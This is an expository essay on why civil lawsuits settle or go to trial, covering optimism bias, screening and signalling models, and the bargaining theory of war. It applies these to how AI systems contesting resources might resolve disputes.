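# Litigation settlement in the shadow of trial as a model for resolving disputes between AI systems

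## Why lawsuits and wars pose the same puzzle

In a civil lawsuit, one party, the plaintiff, files a claim in court against another, the defendant, usually for money. If nothing ends the case earlier, it goes to trial, where both sides present evidence and a judge or jury decides whether the defendant must pay, and how much. A settlement is an agreement that ends the dispute without that decision. Typically the defendant pays a sum and the plaintiff drops the claim. Both have a reason to settle, because a trial takes months of their time and adds lawyers' and experts' fees.

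Economists and legal scholars have spent about fifty years asking why some cases go to trial instead of settling. Political scientists ask nearly the same question about war and use nearly the same models.

### The settlement range

Suppose a plaintiff sues for 100, and both sides agree that the plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning the full amount and a 40% chance of getting nothing. A trial would cost each side 10, whoever wins. The plaintiff can then expect to gain 50 from a trial (60 from the verdict minus 10 in costs), and the defendant can expect to lose 70 (60 from the verdict plus 10 in costs). These figures are the parties' outside options, meaning what each expects if they reach no agreement. The plaintiff should accept any settlement above 50, and the defendant should agree to pay any amount below 70. The payments between 50 and 70, which both sides prefer to a trial, form the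 settlement range.

In general, if the plaintiff's chance of winning is *p*, the stakes are *J*, and the plaintiff's and defendant's costs are *C*ₚ and *C*<sub>d</sub>, the range runs from *pJ* − *C*ₚ to *pJ* + *C*<sub>d</sub>. The forecast of the verdict determines where the range lies, and the costs determine how wide it is. If the plaintiff's chance rises to 80%, the range moves to between 70 and 90 but is still 20 wide. If the defendant's costs rise to 30 instead, the top of the original range moves from 70 to 90, and the plaintiff can hold out for more even though its claim is no stronger.

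The example assumes that both parties care only about the average result. People who dislike gambling would give up something to avoid the risk of an all-or-nothing verdict, so the range is wider for them. The example also leaves open which sum between 50 and 70 the parties will choose, and whether they will agree on one at all. Klerman and Lee point out in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a review of the theory of which cases reach trial, that a trial must follow when no sum suits both sides. They note that it is much less obvious to assume the parties always settle when such a sum exists. Most of the disagreement about why trials happen is about this second assumption.

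### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

Because the range depends on what a court would do, courts influence disputes that no judge hears. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979), a study of divorce, gave this idea its usual name. At the time, probably fewer than 10% of divorcing American couples contested any issue in court. The rest bargained "in the shadow of the law", and what a court would order if the talks failed gave each spouse "certain bargaining chips".

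Their simplest illustration is a rule that gives every mother custody of the children and every father visits on two weekends a month. Neither parent would accept a deal that is worse for them than the rule, but they can agree to a different arrangement. A father who badly wants more time with the children can offer money for it, and a mother who finds full custody a burden may accept less money if he takes them more often.

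Mnookin and Kornhauser named five influences on the bargain: the parents' preferences, their legal entitlements, uncertainty about the ruling (together with each side's attitude to risk), the costs of the process, and strategic behaviour. They conceded that no existing theory allowed confident predictions of how a change in the rules would change the outcomes. Preferences alone can rule out a settlement. They describe an angry parent who pursues a hopeless custody fight only to punish the other. If the plaintiff in the running example valued the defendant's ordeal at 25, a trial would be worth 75 to the plaintiff. The defendant will pay no more than 70, so there would be no settlement range.

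*The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a later study based on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, treated as an open question how strongly the law shapes private bargains in practice. It proposed that the effect depends on how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers and whom they turn to for information.

### How often cases settle

Most civil cases in the United States settle, though fewer than lawyers often suppose. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers studied two federal districts in 2009 and put the share at about two thirds. In *Settlement as Construct*, Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024) trained machine-learning models on 11 million entries from dockets, the running logs that courts keep of each case. They found that the parties had resolved all or part of the dispute themselves in about 57% of federal cases. The rate varies widely with the kind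 of claim. In *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, Klerman (2017) reports 84% for cases in which the plaintiff's lawyer worked for a share of the proceeds.

People often cite a much higher figure, 95%. Alexander and colleagues trace it to studies that subtracted trials from cases filed and counted the rest as settlements. But the rest includes many cases that ended in other ways. A judge may dismiss a claim because it has no basis in law, or decide the case on the papers because the evidence leaves no real dispute of fact. A defendant may fail to respond and lose by default, or a plaintiff may give up. A court that tries 4% of its cases could therefore have a settlement rate of 90% or 20%.

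Alexander and colleagues found that parties often settle with one defendant, or over one claim, and litigate the rest. Prescott and Spier (2016), in *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement*, call "trial versus settlement" a false choice for similar reasons. The simple models leave out these mixtures and compare a single agreement with a single costly court decision.

Settlement is generally rarer outside the United States, and many court systems settle a fifth of cases or fewer. Official totals look higher where they also count mediation and other alternatives to judgment: about 39% in Japan in 2011, 48% in Germany in 2010 and 37% in China in 2017. *Settlement Around the World* (Yun-chien Chang and Klerman, 2023) is about settlement rates in the largest economies. In *New Empirical Tests for Classic Litigation Selection Models*, Chang and Hubbard (2021) used data from what they call a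 "low settlement environment" to test theories that American scholars had developed at home. If saving the cost of a trial were all that mattered, hardly any places should have such low settlement rates.

### War as a costly lottery

The same reasoning applies to a war over territory. Suppose State B holds a territory worth 100 and State A claims it. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of taking the whole territory, and the war costs each side the equivalent of 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so B should prefer handing over anything up to 70 to fighting. The range of peaceful bargains again runs from 50 to 70. The calculation doesn't depend on the contestants being states, so the range is the same for two AI systems that contest a block of computing capacity worth 100 to each, with the same odds and costs of conflict.

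Hubbard (2018), in *Stalling, Conflict, and Settlement*, compares a lawsuit with an invasion in this way and concludes that both pose a single "puzzle of conflict", which two groups of scholars have studied separately.

The standard statement of the puzzle for war is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which models war as a costly lottery, a gamble with known odds that destroys value for both sides. Both states prefer any bargain between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to war, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c* terms are each side's costs as a fraction of the prize's value. Here that range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If the prize is worth more and the costs of war stay the same, the range is a smaller share of the prize. For example, if the territory were worth 1,000 and the war still cost each side 10, the range would run from 590 to 610, or 2% of the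 prize instead of 20%.

The result rests on three assumptions: there is some true probability that A would win, neither side enjoys gambling with the stakes, and the prize is divisible. Fearon considers none of them especially strong, and together they undercut several familiar explanations of war. One is that states fight when each expects to gain more than it loses, but A, which expects 50 from a war, would still do better with 55 from a treaty. Another, which Fearon takes from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, is that no world government exists to prevent the use of force. This explains why states are free to fight, but not why they do so when a bargain would leave both better off. The two sides could have agreed beforehand to the same division of territory that the war produced and avoided the losses, so a rational explanation must include what kept them from doing so.

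Fearon offers three answers.

The first is private information (facts bearing on the outcome that one side knows and the other does not) combined with reasons to misstate it. Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of victory from 60% to 85%. A will then refuse anything below 75, while B, which still believes the chance is 60%, will offer at most 70. A could announce the weapon, but B would have little reason to believe it, because A would gain from making the same announcement without one. Showing the weapon may make it less effective. On this account, the explanation for the war has to be whatever makes talk between the two governments unreliable, since they could otherwise tell each other what they know.

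Fearon's second answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely offer its neighbour a generous division today, but both know that in ten years it will be able to demand more. The neighbour may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon attributes preventive wars to the lack of a binding promise rather than to the shift in power itself, because with such a promise the two states could divide the gains over time. Lawsuits differ here because a court will ordinarily enforce a settlement as a contract.

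The third answer is that some goods, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon finds this answer the least convincing because states can add cash or concessions on other matters, take turns, or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery to avoid war. States do not always use these methods. For example, nobody proposed alternating reigns in the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish crown, which led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon suspects that domestic politics usually explains why states fail to split a prize.

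These answers explain how rational states could end up at war, but not why a particular crisis ends in one. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, the models may be good at identifying what makes conflict more likely across many disputes but bad at predicting which ones turn violent.

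### The question about AI systems

If two AI systems dispute something worth 100, fighting would cost each of them 10, and both agree that one would win with 60% probability, a third party could award that system 60 and the other 40. Each would end up 10 better off, on average, than by fighting. A forecast-based award like this gives each side about what it could expect from fighting, without the cost of the fight. When such awards could replace conflict between AI systems, and what would make the losing side comply, depend on why bargaining fails. If the systems can work out the 60% figure themselves, they hardly need an adjudicator, and if something else divides them, announcing the figure may not help.

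Research on litigation offers three explanations for why cases go to trial. The first is that the parties are too optimistic. If a plaintiff who expects to win with 80% probability wants at least 70, and a defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at 50% will pay at most 60, no settlement is acceptable to both. The second is private information, which is also Fearon's first answer: the side with the weaker case has reason to bargain as if its case were strong. The third is that trials can happen even when both sides know the odds. A party may simply want its day in court, a motive that Daughety and Reinganum (2014) list alongside optimism and private information in *Settlement and Trial*. In Hubbard's model, the threat of stalling forces a plaintiff to sue. A good forecast that both sides trusted would correct the optimism, and compulsory disclosure might reveal the private information, but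 even with both, a party that wants the fight or profits from delay could still refuse to settle.

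## The view that trials come from mistaken optimism

Optimism prevents a settlement only if the two sides' estimates of the outcome are far enough apart. In separate papers between 1971 and 1973, William Landes, J. P. Gould and Richard Posner worked out how far apart they must be, a result now called the Landes-Posner-Gould condition.

### The Landes-Posner-Gould condition

Let *P*ₚ be the plaintiff's estimate of its own chance of winning and *P*<sub>d</sub> the defendant's estimate of the same thing, the plaintiff's chance. An optimistic defendant therefore has a low *P*<sub>d</sub>. With stakes *J*, the plaintiff expects *P*ₚ*J* − *C*ₚ from a trial and will refuse anything less. The defendant expects to lose *P*<sub>d</sub>*J* + *C*<sub>d</sub> and will refuse to pay anything more. They cannot settle if the plaintiff's minimum is above the defendant's maximum:

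*P*ₚ*J* − *C*ₚ > *P*<sub>d</sub>*J* + *C*<sub>d</sub>

Moving the estimates to one side and the costs to the other gives

(*P*ₚ − *P*<sub>d</sub>) × *J* > *C*ₚ + *C*<sub>d</sub>

So a case goes to trial when the gap between the two estimates, times the stakes, exceeds the costs that a settlement would save. In the running example, the stakes are 100 and the two sides' costs total 20, so a trial requires a gap of more than 20 percentage points. If the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 70% and the defendant puts it at 40%, the plaintiff wants at least 60 and the defendant will pay at most 50, so they go to trial. If the estimates are 60% and 45%, the plaintiff wants at least 50 and the defendant will pay up to 55, so they settle.

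Whether the parties settle depends only on the gap between their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, not on the accuracy of either estimate. Suppose the true chance is 60%. Two parties who both believe it is 80% will still settle. But if the defendant correctly believes it is 60% and the plaintiff believes it is 85%, they will go to trial.

The threshold depends on the stakes and the costs. If the stakes were 1,000 and the costs stayed the same, a gap of just over 2 points would be enough for a trial. Klerman and Lee's version also subtracts the cost of reaching a settlement. If negotiating costs each side 3, settling saves them only 14 together, and the threshold falls to 14 points. The stakes can also differ between the parties. A defendant that put the plaintiff's chance at 40% but would lose a further 50 in reputation from a defeat would pay up to 70, so the 70%-against-40%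 case would settle.

On this view, a misjudgement larger than the cost of the trial is enough to cause one, even if neither side lies, keeps a secret or wishes the other harm. The mistakes could be random, as in a later model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, because by chance some plaintiffs will guess too high while their opponents guess too low. But trials will be more common if people tend to err in their own favour, and there is good experimental evidence that they do.

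### One case file, two predictions

George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff, Colin Camerer and Linda Babcock ran the best-known test in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993). They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony from a real accident case, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they had half an hour to settle. If they failed, the plaintiff received the $30,560 that a judge had awarded after reading the same material, and both sides paid legal costs. The students didn't know the size of the award. The defendant started with $10 of real money and paid the plaintiff $1 for every $10,000 of the settlement or award.

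Before bargaining, each student privately wrote down a prediction of the award and the settlement they considered fair. According to McAdams's (1998) review of experiments in law and economics, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants', and the settlements they considered fair were $17,709 higher. Both students in a pair knew they had the same information, so secret evidence cannot explain the difference.

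Pairs with wider gaps also settled less often, but that doesn't prove that the gaps caused the failures. Stubborn people, for example, might both predict awards in their own favour and refuse to compromise. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the same four researchers addressed this by varying when students learned their roles. Some learned them before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. The first group settled 72% of the time and the second 94%, and only the first group's predictions differed by role. According to Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the design relies on the idea that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

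If biased reading causes the failures, correcting it should bring more settlements. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested this on 49 pairs of business students with the same accident case. In 23 of the pairs, the students read the file in their roles and then listed the weaknesses in their own case. This cut the average gap between the two sides' predictions from $21,783 to $4,676. Only one of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. The students expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they were immune.

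The experiments fit the Landes-Posner-Gould condition less well in other ways. The condition implies that higher trial costs should produce more settlements, but in the 1993 experiment the level of costs made no significant difference. Linda Stanley and Don Coursey had found the same in 1990 with a simpler game, in which a chip drawn from an urn decided the "trial". (They did find that players settled more often when they could sample more chips first, as the optimism view predicts.)

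The size of the gaps between the two sides' predictions is also a problem for this view. In the 1997 experiment, the predictions of pairs who failed to settle were $41,800 apart on average, compared with $6,562 for pairs who settled. But each side paid $5,000 for every five minutes without a deal, so a pair that never settled lost about $50,000 in fees. The typical failing pair could therefore have gained by settling at the start. Each side may have held out in the hope that the other would give in, and by the last few minutes they had already paid most of the fees, so settling would have saved them little.

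Loewenstein and colleagues suggested instead that people bargain partly over what they think is fair, which trial costs don't affect. In their data, disagreement about the fair amount predicted failure to settle slightly better than disagreement about the expected award. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reports self-serving views of fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. If disagreement about fairness is the main obstacle to settlement, a better forecast of the verdict would remove only part of it.

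### Lawyers' forecasts and rejected offers

Students role-playing for small sums may be more naive than professionals. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers with a case due for trial to name the minimum outcome they would count as a win and estimate their chance of achieving it. The researchers then followed up 481 of the cases. On average the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance, and they reached their goal 57% of the time. Those who were 86% to 100% confident succeeded in about 70% of cases, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

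Most of the excess confidence in civil cases was on the plaintiffs' side. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected to succeed 65% of the time and succeeded 52%, while defence lawyers expected 65% and achieved 63%. If two opposing lawyers made these average errors in the same case, their estimates would be about 16 points apart. That gap is too small to cause a trial in the running example, although many individual lawyers must have been much further off. The comparison is rough because the lawyers chose their own goals, and both sides can sometimes meet theirs. Lawyers also choose their clients, so the survey, unlike the experiments, can't show that representing a side causes the bias.

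Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as the rest. One reason may be that lawyers misremember their failures. At the follow-up, 66% said they had reached their goal, and two thirds of those who had missed it were pleased with the result. Lawyers who listed reasons why they might fail before giving an estimate had the same average confidence, 64%, as those who did not. This remedy worked on the students studied by Babcock and colleagues, but it may not work on professionals. The two tasks differed, however, since the students listed weaknesses in a file they had just read, while the lawyers often blamed unpredictable judges, juries or witnesses.

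*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) compared the last offers in failed negotiations with what the court or arbitrator later awarded, using 2,054 California cases from 2002 to 2005. In 61.2% of cases the plaintiff did no better than the offer it had refused, and in 24.3% the defendant did no better than the demand it had refused. These errors cost plaintiffs $43,100 on average and defendants $1.14 million. Earlier studies of California verdicts found similar error rates.

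These figures are weaker evidence of optimism than they look. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning 100, at a cost of 10, is right to refuse an offer of 20, even though it will win nothing 60% of the time. Across all the cases, the average demand was about $667,000, the average offer about $112,000 and the average award about $536,000. Before counting the cost of trial, plaintiffs as a group therefore gained by refusing the offers, and defendants as a group gained by refusing the demands. A defendant who expects to lose may also offer little as a bargaining tactic.

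### Why optimists wait

The Landes-Posner-Gould condition treats settlement as a single decision, but disputes often last for years, and evidence arrives along the way. The economist Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2004 that the prospect of new evidence can delay settlement rather than hasten it. Each side expects the evidence to prove it right, so each would rather wait and bargain after the other has seen its mistake. The delay depends on this hope of persuading the other side. In Yildiz's earlier model, from 2003, parties who expect to stay optimistic for long enough agree immediately.

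Vasserman and Yildiz (2018), in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, apply the idea to lawsuits. In their model, a decisive piece of evidence, such as an internal memo, may turn up at any time before the trial and reveal how the judge will rule. Once it does, the parties settle immediately. Suppose they would settle for 100 if the memo helped the plaintiff and for nothing if it didn't. A plaintiff who thinks the memo has a 70% chance of helping it expects to receive 70 on average, while a defendant who puts that chance at 40% expects to pay 40. Together they expect to be 30 better off than is possible, because the defendant pays whatever the plaintiff receives. If the memo has a 10% chance of appearing in any month, waiting a month seems to be worth 3 to the pair. They will wait if a month's delay costs them less than 3 in total, and settle if it costs more.

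How long the parties wait to settle depends on how optimistic they are and which side is the stronger bargainer. A plaintiff in a strong bargaining position can also claim part of the legal costs that an early settlement would save the defendant. The settlement it hopes for after good news is therefore largest early on, and it has less reason to wait as the trial approaches. Very optimistic parties go to trial unless the evidence appears first. Moderately optimistic parties settle on the last possible day, and less optimistic ones settle somewhat earlier. If the defendant is the stronger bargainer, the parties settle either at the start or on the last day, unless evidence arrives in between.

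The model therefore predicts many settlements at the beginning and end, and few in the middle. Vasserman and Yildiz cite a study of civil cases in Arizona in which 70% settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13% on the date itself. But they note that some models based on private information predict the same pattern, so the timing of settlements can't show which explanation is right.

### Should disagreement correct itself?

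The main objection to the optimism view is that a rational party should learn from the disagreement itself. If a plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 70% and learns that equally competent lawyers on the other side put it at 40%, it has reason to think its estimate is too high. The defendant has the same reason to raise its estimate of the plaintiff's chance. Robert Aumann proved a strict version of this in 1976. If two people start from the same prior beliefs, update them correctly on what they learn, and each knows the other's current estimate (and knows that the other knows, and so on), their estimates must be equal. A persistent gap therefore needs some other explanation.

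Vasserman and Yildiz reply that real litigants don't fit the theorem's assumptions. If lawyers shared a prior and differed only in what they had learned about their cases, their confidence would match their success rate on average, but the survey by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues shows that it doesn't. Vasserman and Yildiz also cite a 1983 experiment on arbitration in which the arbitrator must pick one side's final offer. Participants put their own offer's chance of winning at 68% on average, when the true average had to be 50%.

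The experiments with the accident case suggest why the correction fails. People who think their opponent is biased and they are not will treat disagreement as a sign of the opponent's bias. In a real negotiation, they also have good reason to doubt what the opponent says, because a defendant gains by claiming that the plaintiff's case is weak, whether or not the defendant believes it. I find the reply convincing for human litigants, but it depends on them reasoning badly, so it doesn't support the optimism view for parties that reason well.

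### What changes if the parties are calibrated

Mistaken optimism explains much less well why AI systems that forecast accurately would fight rather than settle. A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% succeed. If two AI systems are both calibrated over the same set of disputes, each one's estimates must average to the rate at which claimants actually win. The average gap between their estimates is then zero, so neither system has the self-serving bias found in students and lawyers.

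AI systems would not automatically make well-calibrated forecasts. A system that makes its forecast while preparing one side's case might read the evidence in that side's favor, as the students did when they knew their roles. The 1995 experiment suggests that a system should make its forecast before it is assigned a side, though the experiment's subjects were people.

Even perfectly calibrated parties can disagree about a particular dispute. Suppose that claimants win 80% of the time in half of all disputes and 20% of the time in the other half, and that only the defendant can tell which kind it is facing. The plaintiff can't tell, so it estimates 50% every time, and both parties are calibrated. With stakes of 100 and trial costs of 10 each, the plaintiff always wants at least 40. A defendant facing a strong claim would pay up to 90, so those disputes can settle, but a defendant facing a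 weak claim would pay at most 30, so the Landes-Posner-Gould condition predicts a trial. The plaintiff would accept less if it knew its claim was weak, but it has little reason to take the defendant's word for that.

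## The view that trials come from private information

Suppose the plaintiff in the last example can make one demand, which the defendant must accept or refuse. The plaintiff cannot tell whether its chance of winning is 80% or 20%. If it demands 30, every defendant pays. If it demands 90, half of the defendants pay and the rest go to trial, where the plaintiff's weak claim brings it 10 on average (20 from the verdict minus 10 in costs). Demanding 90 therefore brings in 50 on average, so the plaintiff demands 90 and accepts a 50% risk of a trial.

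*Economic Theories of Settlement Bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) attributes such trials to "rational wariness", as opposed to the "intransigence" of parties whose estimates cannot be reconciled. According to *Settlement* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2012), Ivan P'ng published the first model of this strategic kind in 1983. Two later models, one by Lucian Bebchuk and one by Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, became standard. They differ in which side makes the offer.

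### When the uninformed side makes the demand

Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, studied screening, in which the uninformed side makes an offer that some types of opponent accept and others reject. The defendant knows the plaintiff's chance of winning, *p*, and this value defines the defendant's type. The plaintiff knows only how *p* varies across similar cases, where *F*(*x*) is the share of cases with *p* below *x* and *f*(*x*) is the density at *x*. Both sides know the stakes and the costs.

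A defendant accepts a demand *S* if a trial would cost it at least as much, that is, if *S* ≤ *pJ* + *C*<sub>d</sub>. Each demand therefore makes one type, *q*, indifferent, with *S* = *qJ* + *C*<sub>d</sub>. Defendants who face a stronger claim than *q* pay, and those who face a weaker one go to trial. The plaintiff's average return is

(1 − *F*(*q*)) × (*qJ* + *C*<sub>d</sub>) + ∫ (*xJ* − *C*ₚ) *f*(*x*) d*x*

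where the integral covers all the types below *q*.

If the plaintiff aims at a slightly higher *q*, it collects more from everyone who still pays, which is worth *J* × (1 − *F*(*q*)) per unit of *q*. It also loses *f*(*q*) settlements per unit. Each of those would have brought it *qJ* + *C*<sub>d</sub>, and the trial that replaces it brings *qJ* − *C*ₚ, so each lost settlement costs the plaintiff both sides' legal costs. At the best demand the gain and the loss are equal:

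(1 − *F*(*q*)) / *f*(*q*) = (*C*ₚ + *C*<sub>d</sub>) / *J*

In the running example, the stakes are 100 and each side's costs are 10. If *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the left side is 0.7 − *q* and the right side is 0.2. So *q* is 0.5, the plaintiff demands 60, and half the cases go to trial.

| Demand | Defendants who pay | Cases tried | Plaintiff's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
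| 40 | all | 0% | 40 |
| 50 | those facing a chance above 40% | 25% | 43.75 |
| 60 | those facing a chance above 50% | 50% | 45 |
| 70 | those facing a chance above 60% | 75% | 43.75 |
| 80 | none | 100% | 40 |

The Landes-Posner-Gould condition predicts no trials here, because the plaintiff's best estimate of its chance of winning, 50%, is never more than 20 points above the defendant's. In Bebchuk's model, a case goes to trial even when the true chance is 49% and the two estimates are one point apart, because the plaintiff has to bargain with the whole range of possible defendants in mind.

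The defendants who go to trial are those with the strongest defences, so plaintiffs win 40% of tried cases, whereas they would win 50% if every case were tried. The other defendants settle, and they benefit because the plaintiff doesn't know how strong their defences are. For example, a defendant with a 70% chance of losing would have paid 80 to settle but pays only 60.

If *p* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the plaintiff does best by demanding 50, which every defendant accepts. Daughety and Reinganum show that when all values of *p* are equally likely, as here, trials occur only if the range of expected verdicts is wider than the two sides' combined costs. The original range was 40 wide, and the narrower one is 20, equal to the combined costs. Doubling the stakes in the original example raises the share of cases tried from 50% to 75%, and doubling both sides' costs instead reduces it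 to zero. Moving costs from one side to the other changes the demand but not the share of cases tried.

### When the informed side makes the demand

In 1986 Reinganum and Wilde analysed signalling, in which the informed side makes the offer and the other side infers from it what the informed side knows. In their model, the plaintiff knows how much harm it suffered, while the defendant knows only the range. Suppose both sides agree that the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning, and the damages lie between 60 and 140. The expected verdict, *v*, then lies between 30 and 70, as in the screening example.

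In their solution the plaintiff demands *v* + 10, its true expected verdict plus the defendant's costs. Demands therefore run from 40 to 80, and a defendant who receives a demand for 60 can work out that the expected verdict is 50. A trial would also cost this defendant 60, so it does equally well by paying or refusing. It always accepts the lowest demand, and it refuses higher ones more often:

refusal rate = 1 − exp(−(*S* − *S*<sub>min</sub>) / *C*)

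Here *S*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest demand, 40, and *C* is the two sides' combined costs, 20. The middle type of plaintiff demands 60, which the defendant refuses 63% of the time, and the top type demands 80, which the defendant refuses 86% of the time.

The defendant's refusals keep plaintiffs from bluffing. If the defendant accepted every demand up to 80, every plaintiff would demand 80, and the demand would carry no information. Because the defendant refuses some demands, a plaintiff whose expected verdict is 30 does better by demanding 40, which the defendant always accepts, than by demanding 60. The higher demand would get it 60 in 37% of cases and a trial worth 20 in the rest, an average of about 35. A plaintiff whose expected verdict is 50 does better by demanding 60, which gets it about 47 on average because its trial is worth 40 if the defendant refuses.

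The exact formula follows from the same reasoning. A plaintiff who asks for slightly more gains that amount if the defendant accepts, which happens with probability 1 − *r*(*S*), where *r* is the refusal rate. But the refusal rate rises with the demand at the rate *r*′(*S*), and each additional refusal leaves the plaintiff with *v* − 10 instead of *v* + 10, a loss of *C*. The honest demand is best only if 1 − *r*(*S*) = *C* × *r*′(*S*), and the formula is the solution in which the refusal rate is zero at the lowest demand. *Online Technical Appendix for "Revelation and Suppression of Private Information"* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2019) adds that the refusal rate cannot be flat or falling over any stretch of demands, because every plaintiff in that stretch would then make the highest demand in it.

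Averaged over all plaintiffs, 57% of cases go to trial in the signalling model, slightly more than under screening. If the range of expected verdicts narrows to between 40 and 60, screening produces no trials, but 37% of cases are still tried under signalling. Many cases may therefore go to trial even after evidence removes most of the defendant's uncertainty, if the informed side makes the last offer. The plaintiff would also be better off without its private information. If the defendant could see that the expected verdict was 50, it would pay 60 at once, whereas the plaintiff averages 47 when only it has this information.

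I find this model less convincing than Bebchuk's in one respect. The defendant has to refuse at exactly the right rate, although it gains nothing by refusing in any single case. An insurer with thousands of claims might refuse at that rate to discourage inflated ones, but a defendant sued once has no such reason. The model also has other equilibria. Reinganum and Wilde's *Settlement and Litigation Under Alternative Legal Systems* describes some, in a closely related model, in which plaintiffs with different losses make the same demand. Theorists single out the equilibrium in which demands reveal plaintiffs' losses by restricting what a defendant may infer from a demand it did not expect.

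### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The plaintiff often knows more about its losses, and the defendant more about its own conduct. Much of the theory of two-sided private information concerns a simpler problem, the sale of an object. The seller knows the lowest price it would accept and the buyer knows the highest price it would pay, but neither knows the other's figure.

In 1983 Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a sealed-bid rule for such sales. Each side names a price in secret, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. *Settlement Escrows*, by Gertner and Miller, proposes the same rule for lawsuits. An agent collects a sealed offer and a sealed demand, and if the offer is at least as high as the demand, the court imposes a settlement at the midpoint. Otherwise the agent keeps both figures secret, so the other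 side doesn't learn of a generous offer that fails.

Under this rule both sides gain by shading their bids. Suppose each side's true figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In the best-known equilibrium, the buyer bids two thirds of its figure plus 8⅓, and the seller asks for two thirds of its figure plus 25. A buyer who would pay 80 therefore bids about 62, while a seller who would accept 60 asks for 65, and they miss a deal worth 20. The parties trade only if the buyer's true figure exceeds the seller's by at least 25. They complete 56% of the worthwhile trades but capture 84% of the possible gains, because the missed deals are the least valuable.

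No other procedure could capture all the gains, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved. Their theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The two figures are statistically independent, and their ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a worthwhile deal exists.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.
- Either side may walk away.
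- No outsider adds money.

The obstacle is that a party that reveals its true figure gives up what it could have gained by exaggerating, so the procedure must leave it enough profit to make up for that. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that these profits have to vary with what each party knows, and that the trade doesn't generate enough to pay both. It also gives natural examples in which fully efficient trade becomes possible once the assumption about money is dropped. The losses are also limited in many cases. If the seller's median figure is below the buyer's, a single fixed price loses at most half the possible gains, according to *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007).

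The theorem does not apply to every lawsuit or war. Suppose both sides know that the expected verdict is 60 and each hides only how much a trial would cost it. Both then prefer a payment of 60 to a trial, whatever their costs are, so the hidden costs need not prevent a settlement. The theorem does apply if some parties would secretly enjoy the trial enough to outweigh its costs, because a settlement that benefits both sides may then not exist. If the secret is the strength of the case, the least the plaintiff would accept and the most the defendant would pay are no longer independent, because both depend on the same verdict. Daughety and Reinganum treat this link as a basic difference between settling a lawsuit and bargaining in a market.

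AI systems that bargain with private information also miss worthwhile deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading language models, each knowing only its own limit price. Even the most successful model left some gains from trade unrealised, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's result would suggest. Errors also contributed, since such models sometimes accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal. The model that opened far from its limit and then conceded gradually won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. Conceding quickly did not help, since the most accommodating model had the lowest deal rate when it was the buyer.

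### Laboratory tests

Researchers can control who knows what in a laboratory, but not in real lawsuits. Pecorino and Van Boening (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Signaling and Screening Models of Litigation*, had people play the signalling and screening games with the same stakes and costs, and varied only which side made the final offer. In the later rounds, over 90% of offers were consistent with the theory, and the two games produced about the same rate of disputes. Strange offers were more common in the signalling game, where one player decides whether to bluff and the other has to guess whether they are bluffing, but these offers became rarer with practice. However, making the final offer raised a player's earnings by much less than the theory predicted.

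An earlier experiment, reported in *An Empirical Analysis of Bargaining with Voluntary Transmission of Private Information* (Pecorino and Van Boening, 2004), tested whether talk could solve the problem by letting plaintiffs send messages that nobody could verify. Defendants gave the messages some weight, but plaintiffs with strong cases ended up in just as many disputes as before.

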